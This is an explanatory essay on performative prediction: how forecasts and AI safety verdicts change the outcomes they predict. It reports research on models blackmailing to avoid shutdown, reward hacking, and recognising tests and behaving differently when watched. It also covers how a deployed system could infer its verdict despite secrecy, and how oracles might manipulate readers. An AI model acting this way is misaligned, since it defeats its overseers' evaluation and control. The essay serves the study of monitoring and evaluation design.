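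The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If each new training set is 10% human text and 90% text from the latest model, the difference between the model's text and human text shrinks by a tenth each round. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds new text in the same proportions, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold each time the difference halves. These rates are idealised because Hardt assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

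### Other ways to relax the conditions

Several other recent papers weaken the 2020 conditions. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) extends the convergence result to nonlinear models, using a new definition of sensitivity and a parameter that the user can adjust to ensure convergence. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies when several agents jointly converge if they retrain at the same time on data they all influence, as competing navigation apps do.

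Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once retraining stops being a contraction, finding a stable model becomes as hard as finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem. Computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for that, so a stable model, like a correct forecast, may exist even though nobody can find it in a reasonable time.

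Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brought about. A company can build such a mixture by retraining on all the data it has ever collected, instead of only the latest, and then choosing at random among the models it has produced. They proved that if the loss is strongly convex, as the squared error of a single forecast is, this mixture approaches stability however people react, even if their behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. For squared-error models that predict from the features of each case, their proof requires a different way of updating the model.

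In the release example, the evaluator would announce the average failure rate of all earlier batches. Starting again at 0.20, she announces 0.02, then 0.11, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.092, and her forecasts gradually approach 0.10. Some fall just below the threshold and some on or above it, so the operator adds safeguards in about five batches out of nine. The overall failure rate is then 0.10, which matches her forecasts, but each batch fails at a rate of either 0.02 or 0.20, and her forecast gives the operator almost no idea which.

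Farina and Perdomo note that a stable mixture is sometimes, but not always, optimal. In this case the stable mixture has an expected squared error of 0.09, more than three times the 0.026 the evaluator would get by always announcing 0.10.

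## Measured effects of forecasts on people and on AI models

The theory describes what happens for a given response function, but not how strongly real people or AI models respond to forecasts. Researchers have measured this in only a few settings, and the effects they found range from none to large.

### Why reactions are hard to measure

Suppose that 30% of a group of patients return to hospital within a month, and the hospital adopts a model that correctly forecasts 30% for them. On half the wards, staff respond by arranging follow-up care, and 15% of these patients return. On the other half, staff decide that these patients will probably return regardless, so they do less, and 45% return. Overall, 30% still return, because the self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactions cancel out. Anyone who compares the overall figures before and after will conclude that the model is well calibrated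 and that nobody reacted to it, although it changed the odds for every patient.

A forecast that prevents the outcome it predicts looks inaccurate. In the release example, if the evaluator announces a 0.20 probability of failure, the operator adds safeguards and only 2% of such systems fail. The evaluator then appears to have overestimated the risk tenfold, even though 0.20 was correct for a system without safeguards. A self-fulfilling forecast looks accurate because it caused the outcome it predicted.

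The records may also leave out the cases needed to answer the question. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a bank that uses a model to approve loans has repayment data only for the loans it approved, so it never learns how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

To measure a reaction to a forecast, researchers need similar cases that received different forecasts for reasons unrelated to their prospects. They can assign forecasts at random, or compare people just above and just below a cut-off. Few have done so. Gower-Winter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no data set in which anyone had detected a model changing its own data, so they added the effect to theirs. Their test replaces real predictions with an arbitrary pattern, and it became less sensitive as they applied the pattern to fewer cases. A company that wants a clear answer therefore has to give up many useful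 predictions.

### Patients and pupils

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate. Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who die from those who survive. They usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

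An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of a hospital's cancer patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. With treatment, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second die within a year. A model that forecasts exactly these figures has an AUROC of 0.60. Doctors then decide to spare patients with a forecast above 50% a gruelling treatment that seems futile. Without it, 80% of the patients with fast-growing tumours die within a year. The AUROC rises to 0.71 because patients with high forecasts now die more often. The model has improved by the usual measure, even though its forecasts led to the deaths of one in five patients with fast-growing tumours.

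A calibration check would catch this, since the model forecasts that 60% will die and 80% do. But if the hospital retrains the model, the new forecast will be 80%, which is performatively stable and gives the doctors an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model is useless for decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it. Good calibration at both times means that patients with a given forecast die at the same rate as before, though some may have gained while others lost, as on the wards above. So a hospital can't treat good calibration after deployment as evidence that the model helps. These mathematical results don't show how many hospitals use a harmful model of this kind.

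Wisconsin's public schools use a Dropout Early Warning System that estimates each pupil's risk of not graduating, so that staff can help those at risk. If the system works, it should defeat its own forecasts. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They compared pupils whose scores fell just above or below the cut-offs between risk labels, who should otherwise be much alike.

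Wisconsin's system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It raised graduation by a single-digit percentage at best, and Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out that it had no effect. The comparison applies most directly to pupils near a cut-off, and it can't show whether schools ignored the labels or acted on them without success. Perdomo and colleagues also argued that schools could direct help just as efficiently using only information about a pupil's school and district. In Wisconsin, then, g was probably close to flat, and better forecasts of individual pupils wouldn't have changed much.

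### Voters and search engines

The oldest worry in this literature is that election forecasts affect voting. A forecast that one candidate will win easily might attract voters who like to back a winner, or it might persuade the leader's supporters to stay at home. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that forecasts stated as a probability of winning made people more certain of the result than forecasts of vote share, and that some people confused the two numbers. Probability forecasts also reduced turnout in a game in which voting cost the players money. This shows that forecasts can discourage voting, but the game involved only small payments, and in real elections habit and duty also bring people to the polls.

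In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) tested whether polls affect turnout. Before the 2010 US governors' elections, they showed voters different polls, some suggesting a close race and others a comfortable lead. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the closeness of the polls and turnout. The result applies to governors' races and to information that voters received once, so it doesn't rule out an effect from months of coverage of a presidential forecast. It does suggest that a forecast can change beliefs without changing behaviour.

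Donors and party officials may react more. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, affect politics mainly through them and through the media. He cites earlier research that found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed, depend on context and are often overstated. His own evidence concerns prices. After the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the price of a Trump victory on the market Polymarket rose by about 11 cents on the dollar, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose by about as much and stayed there.

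Nechepurenko predicts that lasting price moves of this kind influence donors and journalists more than brief ones, and he built an index to rank the moves. He did not measure what donors or journalists did, and the index relies partly on his rough judgements where data were missing. By his definition, a market has this kind of influence only if the outcome changes when the price does, and that can't be established from a record of prices.

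The evidence is much clearer for search engines, which rank pages by how useful they predict each will be. People tend to click on whatever is near the top. *An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of position separately from page quality, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged its users' search results without drawing attention to the change. Over tens of thousands of clicks, the same pages lost a substantial share of their visitors when the extension moved them down.

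The experiment shows how position affects clicks among people willing to install the extension, but not whether they ended up with worse information or what would happen over years as websites adapted to a new ranking. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the ability to steer people in this way "performative power" and suggest that regulators could use the concept in antitrust cases.

The search results and the voting results plausibly differ because fewer steps separate the forecast from the outcome in search. A ranking determines what people see first, while a poll has to reach a voter, change her mind about the race, and then outweigh her other reasons for voting. In Wisconsin, a label had to lead a school to act, and the action had to work. The operator in the release example is closer to the search engine's users because he has tied his decision directly to the forecast.

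### Text about misaligned AI

The best-studied way forecasts can affect AI models is through training data. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner argued in 2025 that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals might become more likely to adopt such goals, and he called on companies to test for this. Tice and colleagues tested it with the small models described earlier and found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than adding documents about misbehaving ones.

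Some of the effect of the good examples lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training as assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the extra good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. When they added the good examples only in a short extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as many documents, the rate after assistant training was 15%, nearly as low as the 13% they got by adding them throughout. The good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

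The effect of the bad examples is much less certain than that of the good examples. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Their error bars show how much the answers vary with the wording of the question, not how much they would vary if the models were trained again. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points, which might be partly due to chance, though the paper cites research suggesting that repeated runs usually give similar results. The 36-point drop from the good examples is much less likely to be due to chance.

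Tice and colleagues posted an earlier draft of the study for comments in December 2025. In that draft, bad examples had a much larger effect, an increase from 41% to 61%, and the effect carried over to questions for which they had written no documents. In the published version, it didn't carry over. The two results may be compatible, because the draft's experiments added the documents only in the last part of training, where the later experiments also found the strongest effects. But they show that the size of the effect depends heavily on how the documents are added to the training.

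Tice and colleagues also withdrew the draft's finding that further training on harmless material, such as coding exercises, undid the assistant training and returned models to the habits they had learned earlier. The effect disappeared when they repeated the further training with about a hundred times more data, and they wrote that they had mostly been reading patterns into noise.

The closest thing to a replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI used 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had written to train a model the size of its o4-mini, which is closer to a commercial product. It trained one copy on documents about AIs that behaved well, a second on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but without safety training, which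 might have masked the effect.

On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in that study. On five of seven conversation tests, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored about the same. On one of the other two, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better, contrary to expectation. Both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. On tests of agentic tasks such as coding, there was no significant difference on average.

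OpenAI suggests that reading documents about misalignment of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more easily. It also offers a less comforting explanation, that such documents may make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, but it didn't check for this. It warns too that 340 million tokens (word fragments) may be too few to have an effect. That is probably not the full explanation, since Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from about 500 million.

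I think the OpenAI result is more relevant to commercial systems, and that it is evidence against a large effect there. But the experiment tested only one model and one kind of document, and it added the documents after the main training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic case study in which models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now believes that Claude's behaviour came originally from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company's statement quoted there doesn't describe a comparison with a model trained without such text. The closest comparison is by Tice and colleagues, whose model made fewer misaligned choices when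 they trained it without most text about AI. But their filter removed nearly a tenth of the training data, including neutral discussion of AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines.

Anthropic has more direct evidence on the remedy. Its summary of the work, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that training on situations very similar to the blackmail test reduced blackmail but didn't improve results on a broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment on tests that looked nothing like the training material. OpenAI's documents were also stories about AIs, but they stuck closely to the scenarios in the test questions, which may be why their effects generalized less. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of document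 in the same model.

Some critics of the idea accept that the mechanism exists. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies to people who had told it to stop publishing stories in which AI takes over. It argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than the text it first learns from, and that any one essay makes very little difference. It adds that if the effect did turn out to matter, companies could remove the offending documents from their training data, which would be easier than persuading everyone to stop writing them.

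The group has an interest in this conclusion, and Tice and colleagues used *AI 2027* as a source for their test questions. But the point about a single essay is still sound, because the effects that Tice and colleagues and OpenAI measured came from hundreds of thousands of documents or more. The argument about later training is weaker. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, later training reduced the differences between models but did not remove them, though their assistant training was simpler than what large companies use.

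### Recognising a test

A model can react to a coming verdict only if it has some idea that it is being judged, so researchers have measured how well models tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real users, and asked which were which. The AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Every model did much better than guessing, but none was close to perfect.

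A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues built on, used 1,000 records and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work. The two studies' figures can't be compared to show a trend, because the records and questions differ. In the 2026 study, each company's newest model did best. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. Anthropic's rose the most, from 0.76 to 0.89, but that compares its small Haiku model with its much larger Opus, so some of the gain probably reflects size.

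Li and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier measurements. Models judge some AI-written replies as more natural than others, and every model they asked rated records containing Claude's replies as most like real use. The choice of AI that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, enough to change the ranking of the models. Models answered "test" about half the time in that part of the study, even though it used only real coding sessions.

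These figures measure recognition when models are asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations in the study came from public collections and may differ from what a company's own users send.

Other studies count how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about whether it was in a test in up to a third of runs. Anthropic found that the rate for its Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% as training went on. These counts are a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

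There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the blackmail scenarios of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic didn't assign those beliefs at random, however, so whatever made a scenario look artificial may also have made blackmail less tempting. Experiments that directly change a model's internal signals avoid this problem. Li and colleagues cite several from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers strengthened or weakened the signals associated with recognising a test, and safety-related behaviour shifted as a result.

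### Showing a model its own verdict

None of these experiments gave a model a verdict on its own behaviour and then measured what it did. Someone may have run such an experiment, but the ones covered here don't measure the size of the reaction that matters most for a safety verifier. Documents about AIs in general aren't verdicts on the model that reads them, and a model that recognises a test doesn't yet know the result.

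The closest test on AI models is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Hu and colleagues, which AI Futures Project describes. They trained copies of Claude on invented articles and blog posts about Claude. One copy's documents claimed that Claude constantly "reward-hacks", meaning that it cheats to get a high score without doing the task, while the other's claimed that it never does. On a hard task where cheating was tempting, the copy trained on the claims of cheating cheated more. Most kinds of further training on behaviour then removed nearly all of the difference.

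This is a self-fulfilling reaction, the opposite of what program D does. If models generally respond to claims about themselves in this direction, then a higher forecast of misbehaviour never makes misbehaviour less likely, and at least one correct forecast always exists. But Hu and colleagues delivered the claims through training, which is a far stronger influence than reading a sentence, and whether Claude believed them had no consequences. A model that reads "certified" just before its release may also learn that the inspection is over. AI Futures Project adds, citing an expert it consulted, that documents naming a particular model may have more effect than documents about AI in general, because a later model might think it is the one described. Published safety verdicts are documents of this kind, since they name the model.

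A direct test would be simple to design, since a verdict has only two values. Researchers would tell randomly chosen copies of a model that a verifier had certified it, tell the other copies that it had not, and count how often each group violated the specification. The two rates would estimate a and b, the failure probabilities after each verdict, with the operator's reaction held fixed. However, a capable model may recognise the experiment as a test, in which case the researchers would learn how it responds to a verdict it doesn't believe.

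## Hiding the forecast or the verdict

If a forecast changes the outcome only when somebody learns of it, the simplest response is to keep it secret. The forecaster can hide it from the system it describes, hide it from the people who would act on it, or keep it out of the data that later models learn from. Each measure blocks a different reaction, and none blocks all three.

### Hidden from whom

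**From the predicted system.** Suppose the evaluator in the release example gives her forecast to the operator but hides it from the AI system. A system that would have read the forecast and done the opposite can no longer do so. But the operator still adds safeguards if the forecast is 0.10 or above, so any single number she gives him is wrong. Hiding the result also doesn't stop a system that can run the verifier itself, like program D.

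Hospitals can hide a forecast from the people who act on it by running a silent trial, which *AI as an intervention* describes as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a trial that forecast how long heart patients would stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 and stored the forecasts where clinicians couldn't see them. Staff could not hurry or delay a discharge in response, so any miss was ordinary forecasting error. But no patient benefited from the forecasts. Similarly, in the release example, a silent forecast of 0.20 is exactly right, but one system in five still fails. Accuracy in a silent trial also doesn't show what will happen once staff can see the forecasts.

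**From later training data.** Doctors use a score called ASPRE to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure, and can prescribe aspirin to women at high risk. If a hospital refits the score on its recent patients, the new score will underestimate the danger to high-risk women, because aspirin kept many of them well. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, and fitting the next score only to them. Doctors still use the score to treat everyone else, but those treatments no longer distort the next version.

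The same method would stabilize the forecasts of the evaluator who learns from batches of similar systems. Her forecasts alternated between 0.20 and 0.02 because each batch reflected the operator's response to her previous forecast. If she learns only from systems released without a forecast, she will announce 0.20 and the operator will add safeguards every time.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a related restriction, called consequence-invariance, on how developers train AI predictors. Training may penalise a predictor for inaccurate predictions, but not for the effects of people using those predictions. Readers would still react to the predictions, but training would not directly favour predictors that steer those reactions.

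### The counterfactual oracle

Designers of oracle AI want to reward an answer for being accurate and also to read it, which is what gives an oracle a reason to manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to do both. They assumed the worst about the oracle: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its readers to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

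1. Somebody asks the oracle about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and it produces an answer.
2. Before anyone sees the answer, a random draw decides whether to erase it. Erasures are rare, perhaps one in twenty.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a record of it, waits to see what F turns out to be, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

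The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody sees it, and an unseen answer can't affect F. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. It has to answer before the draw, so it gives the same answer whether or not people end up reading it. Persuading readers to act doesn't increase its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates this with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

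Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned a fixed profit. If it was published, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true when published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

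The design removes one incentive but leaves other dangers. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke calling it safe. For example, training might produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question, or the oracle might expect a hostile group to take control of its rewards and answer to suit that group. Critics in the discussion thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* add that the automatic scorer must withstand a superintelligence, so the design only moves the difficulty to the scorer.

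### How often to erase

The oracle learns only from erased answers, which nobody can use. Suppose a company releases 1,000 similar systems, and the evaluator has to learn their failure rate from erased cases. Without a forecast, the operator leaves out the safeguards, so each system in an erased case fails with probability 0.20. For simplicity, suppose the erased cases come first and the evaluator then announces the share of them that failed. If that share happens to be below 0.10, the operator skips the safeguards for all the remaining systems.

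| Erasure rate | Answers erased | Chance that her estimate is below 0.10 | Expected failures in 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.7% | 41 |
| 5% | 50 | 1.8% | 32 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.2% | 38 |
| 20% | 200 | under 0.1% | 56 |

An operator who always used safeguards would see 20 failures, and one who never did would see 200. With only 10 erasures, the evaluator has about a one-in-ten chance of misleading him about the other 990 systems. With too many erasures, she gives up useful forecasts to improve an estimate that was already good enough.

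The loss per case shrinks as the number of cases grows. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the total loss from using a holdout set can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. At that rate, eight times as many patients means only four times the total loss. A company that releases a single system has no other cases to hold out, so it can either read the forecast or hide it to learn whether it was accurate.

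The oracle also learns from an erasure only if the event still takes place. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. For a safety verdict, that means releasing some systems without a verdict, which nobody should do if a failure could be catastrophic. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this with a design in which erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning. But the design then provides no real erased cases for checking whether the model is right.

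This method also requires that nobody else publish a forecast of the same quantity. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after the first one's forecast is erased, because the first may anticipate this and forecast what happens when people read the second one's answer. Separate companies could make this mistake without noticing. If two evaluators each erase 5% of their forecasts independently, both forecasts are erased in only one case in 400, and in 95% of the cases that each evaluator counts as unread, people read the other's forecast.

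### A forecast for a world in which nobody read it

In the release example, the counterfactual oracle's answer is 0.20, which stops being true once the operator reads it and adds the safeguards.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers it a basic flaw that the question assumes the person asking will never learn the answer, which that person knows to be false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a situation they will no longer be in once they read it.

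Still, a decision-maker often needs the unread forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and doctors who treat in proportion to the forecast. A forecast of 30% would come true, because it would prompt a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. A forecast of 50% would turn out false but get the patient better care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* similarly notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. So a forecast of 0.20 is useful to the operator, provided he understands it as the failure rate without his intervention and doesn't later judge the evaluator by how many of his systems failed.

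The unread forecast also has a clear meaning even when no published forecast could be correct, because its definition isn't circular, as Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. He also suggests comparing the oracle's predictions with and without an erasure to measure how far its answer could move events. For the fictional company, the two figures are 6 and 10.5. In the release example the second figure doesn't exist, which is itself a sign that the answer could move events.

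An oracle whose training includes no erased answers may have no basis for forecasting what would happen if its answer were erased. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends asking an AI for forecasts as if its output were about to be deleted, but acknowledges that any probability could look valid if this scenario contradicts everything in the training data. Its remedy is a second copy of the AI that judges whether revealing the answer would do harm, without changing the answer. Erasing some forecasts is a more direct remedy where people can do without them, because it supplies real examples of the scenario.

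Heitzig's own proposal is to publish a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must contain every probability that could result if readers acted on all or part of it, and nothing else, and the oracle reports the smallest such set. In the release example, the failure rate is 0.20 when nobody has any forecast. Announcing 0.20 leads to 0.02, so the set must also include 0.02. Announcing 0.02 leads back to 0.20, and whatever the operator does on reading both numbers, the result is one of the two, so the oracle reports {0.02, 0.20}. No reaction by the operator can falsify this forecast, but unlike a conditional forecast, it doesn't tell him which number goes with which decision.

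### How a secret verdict gets out

Keeping a verdict from a system is of little use if the system can work it out. Scriven's subject and program D both do this by repeating the predictor's calculation, which they can do only if they have everything that went into it. An evaluator can therefore withhold part of it, such as the scenarios she tests, or decide part of the procedure by a secret random draw. Rummens and Cuypers point out that completely separating the predictor from the system would require what Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information reach the predictor without any influence going back, and that such a membrane is physically impossible. They accept that incomplete separation is enough for many practical purposes. A verifier only needs to keep its influence on the system too small to change what the system does.

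Deployment reveals the verdict more easily. If a company releases certified systems and scraps the rest, a system that serves real customers can conclude that it passed. In the release example, a system that observes it is running without safeguards can conclude that the forecast was below 0.10. Keeping the verdict secret does not prevent this, because the operator's decision depends on the verdict and the system can observe the decision.

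The operator can weaken that evidence. Suppose 60% of candidate systems pass, and he also runs half of those that fail in trials they can't distinguish from deployment. A running system can then infer only a 75% chance that it passed, 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), instead of being certain. If he ran all the failed systems this way, a system would learn nothing from being run about whether it had passed. But running failed systems is acceptable only if he can contain them with safeguards they don't notice.

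A better reply is to keep checking the system after it passes. Dai quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on choosing training cases at random from real use, after the system has acted. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't tell which cases will be used for training. A system that infers from its deployment that it passed still can't infer that nobody will check what it does next. This matters because models already distinguish test records from real ones much better than chance. However, the guarantee covers only typical behaviour. If the operator checks 1% of a million sessions, a system that misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions will do so about 100 times, and the operator will see about one of them.

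A model can also guess its verdict from published methods and past verdicts. If an evaluator has certified 19 of a developer's last 20 models by a published procedure, the next model can guess that it will pass too. This is less of a problem than it looks, because the guess doesn't depend on the current verdict. A system that misbehaves whenever its predecessors passed will do so whatever the evaluator now decides, so she can predict the misbehavior from the same record and refuse to certify the system. Past verdicts can still cause trouble over a series of models, much as retraining does. The evaluator can reduce this trouble by changing her test scenarios and keeping individual results out of training data.

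### Auditing a secret verdict

Outsiders can't check a hidden verdict. An evaluator who keeps her forecasts secret could change them after the event or drop the inaccurate ones, and a developer could claim a pass that it never received.

Delay solves part of this problem. In a silent trial, researchers store the forecasts and compare them with the outcomes later. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of her verdict at once. This is a short code that she can compute from the verdict but that nobody can turn back into it. Since there are only two possible verdicts, she would have to add a long random string before computing the code, or readers could compute it for both and see which one matches. Once the verdict can no longer affect anything, she would reveal it along with the string, and anybody could check that they produce the same code. This would prove that she hadn't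 changed her verdict, but not that her method was good.

Experience in medicine suggests that the habit of checking doesn't develop by itself. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, found 75 that met its criteria, and reported that researchers describe and justify such trials in widely different ways. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that their measures of success also vary widely. An evaluator can answer the objection by giving everything to an independent auditor who has no part in the release decision, but then the public has to trust the auditor.

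### When hiding works

Hiding a forecast from the predicted system works if nobody else was reacting to it, if the system lacks something it would need to calculate the forecast itself, and if it can't infer the verdict from how people treat it. Hiding the forecast from the people who would act on it works for measuring accuracy, as long as nobody needs to act. Hiding the forecast's consequences from the training data works if there are many similar cases, some of which can safely go without a forecast, and if no other published forecast takes its place.

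The release example fails the first two tests, because the operator is the one who reacts and he needs the forecast to decide. Holding back some cases would still let the evaluator learn the figure of 0.20. The operator could use that figure if she labelled it as the failure rate without safeguards, but she would then no longer be hiding anything from him.

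## Committing before the verdict and forecasting each case separately

Hiding the forecast fails in the release example because the operator has to read it to use it. Another approach is to leave the forecast in the open but have the system commit first, giving up its freedom to choose later. Ismael's box defeats its predictor only because it picks a colour after the prediction arrives. If its owner had to set the colour and lock the box first, anyone who saw the setting could predict the light.

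The developer and the operator can each make a commitment before a verifier issues its verdict. The developer can keep the system's policy fixed by freezing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), giving the system no memory between sessions, and cutting off its access to the verdict. The operator can commit to a response, for instance by promising to run a certified system as it is and to add safeguards to an uncertified one.

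| | Operator decides after the verdict | Operator has fixed his response to each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **System can react to the verdict** | The verifier has to guess both reactions. | The verifier knows what the operator will do, but not how the system will react. |
| **Policy is fixed and has no access to the verdict** | The system no longer reacts. The verifier can work out what happens under each response, but not which one the operator will choose. | The verifier can work out the outcome of every verdict, but there may still be no single correct forecast. |

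The release example belongs in the bottom right cell. Every number the evaluator can announce is wrong, even though the AI system doesn't react to the forecast and she knows the operator's rule. Fixing the operator's response lets her know how he will react, but it doesn't stop him from reacting to the forecast.

The operator could also commit to not reacting. *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that set a different action in advance for each. Under the first kind, the operator promises to add safeguards whatever the forecast, so the failure probability is always 0.02 and a forecast of 0.02 is correct. But he then has no use for the forecast, and he pays for safeguards even on systems that don't need them.

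### Leaders and followers

Game theorists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. A leader moves first, and a follower sees the move and chooses the best reply. The leader can predict that reply, so she picks the move that will leave her best off after it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes how this works when an institution uses a model to judge people. The institution commits to a decision rule and announces it, and people then change their own data if the benefit is worth the effort or expense. Some game the rule, like loan applicants who open credit accounts only to raise their scores, while others really improve, like students who study more. Similarly, a developer who reads a verifier's published method can train a system to pass the tests or make it safer.

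Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that the institution's best move in such a game is the performatively optimal model, because both are defined as the choice with the lowest loss after people have responded.

The operator in the release example can also move first. Suppose he publishes his threshold, and the evaluator then announces whichever number gives her the lowest expected squared error.

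| Threshold | Evaluator announces | Safeguards | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | no | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | yes | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | yes | 0.02 |

An operator who thinks one move ahead chooses 0.02, which gets him both the safeguards and a correct forecast. But a threshold of exactly 0.02 leaves no margin. If he applies 0.021 and she still believes it is 0.02, she announces 0.02, he leaves the safeguards out, and one system in five fails. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) showed that in most games that aren't pure conflict, the leader's textbook commitment stops being the best one if the follower is even slightly unsure what it is. The paper's remedy is to move the commitment slightly back from the edge. Here a threshold of 0.015 would do, and 0.02 would still be the correct forecast.

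The low threshold works only for this system, though. Another system might fail with probability 0.05 without safeguards and 0.005 with them. Under a threshold of 0.015, any forecast of 0.015 or more triggers the safeguards and makes the true probability 0.005, while any lower forecast leaves it at 0.05, so again no single number is correct.

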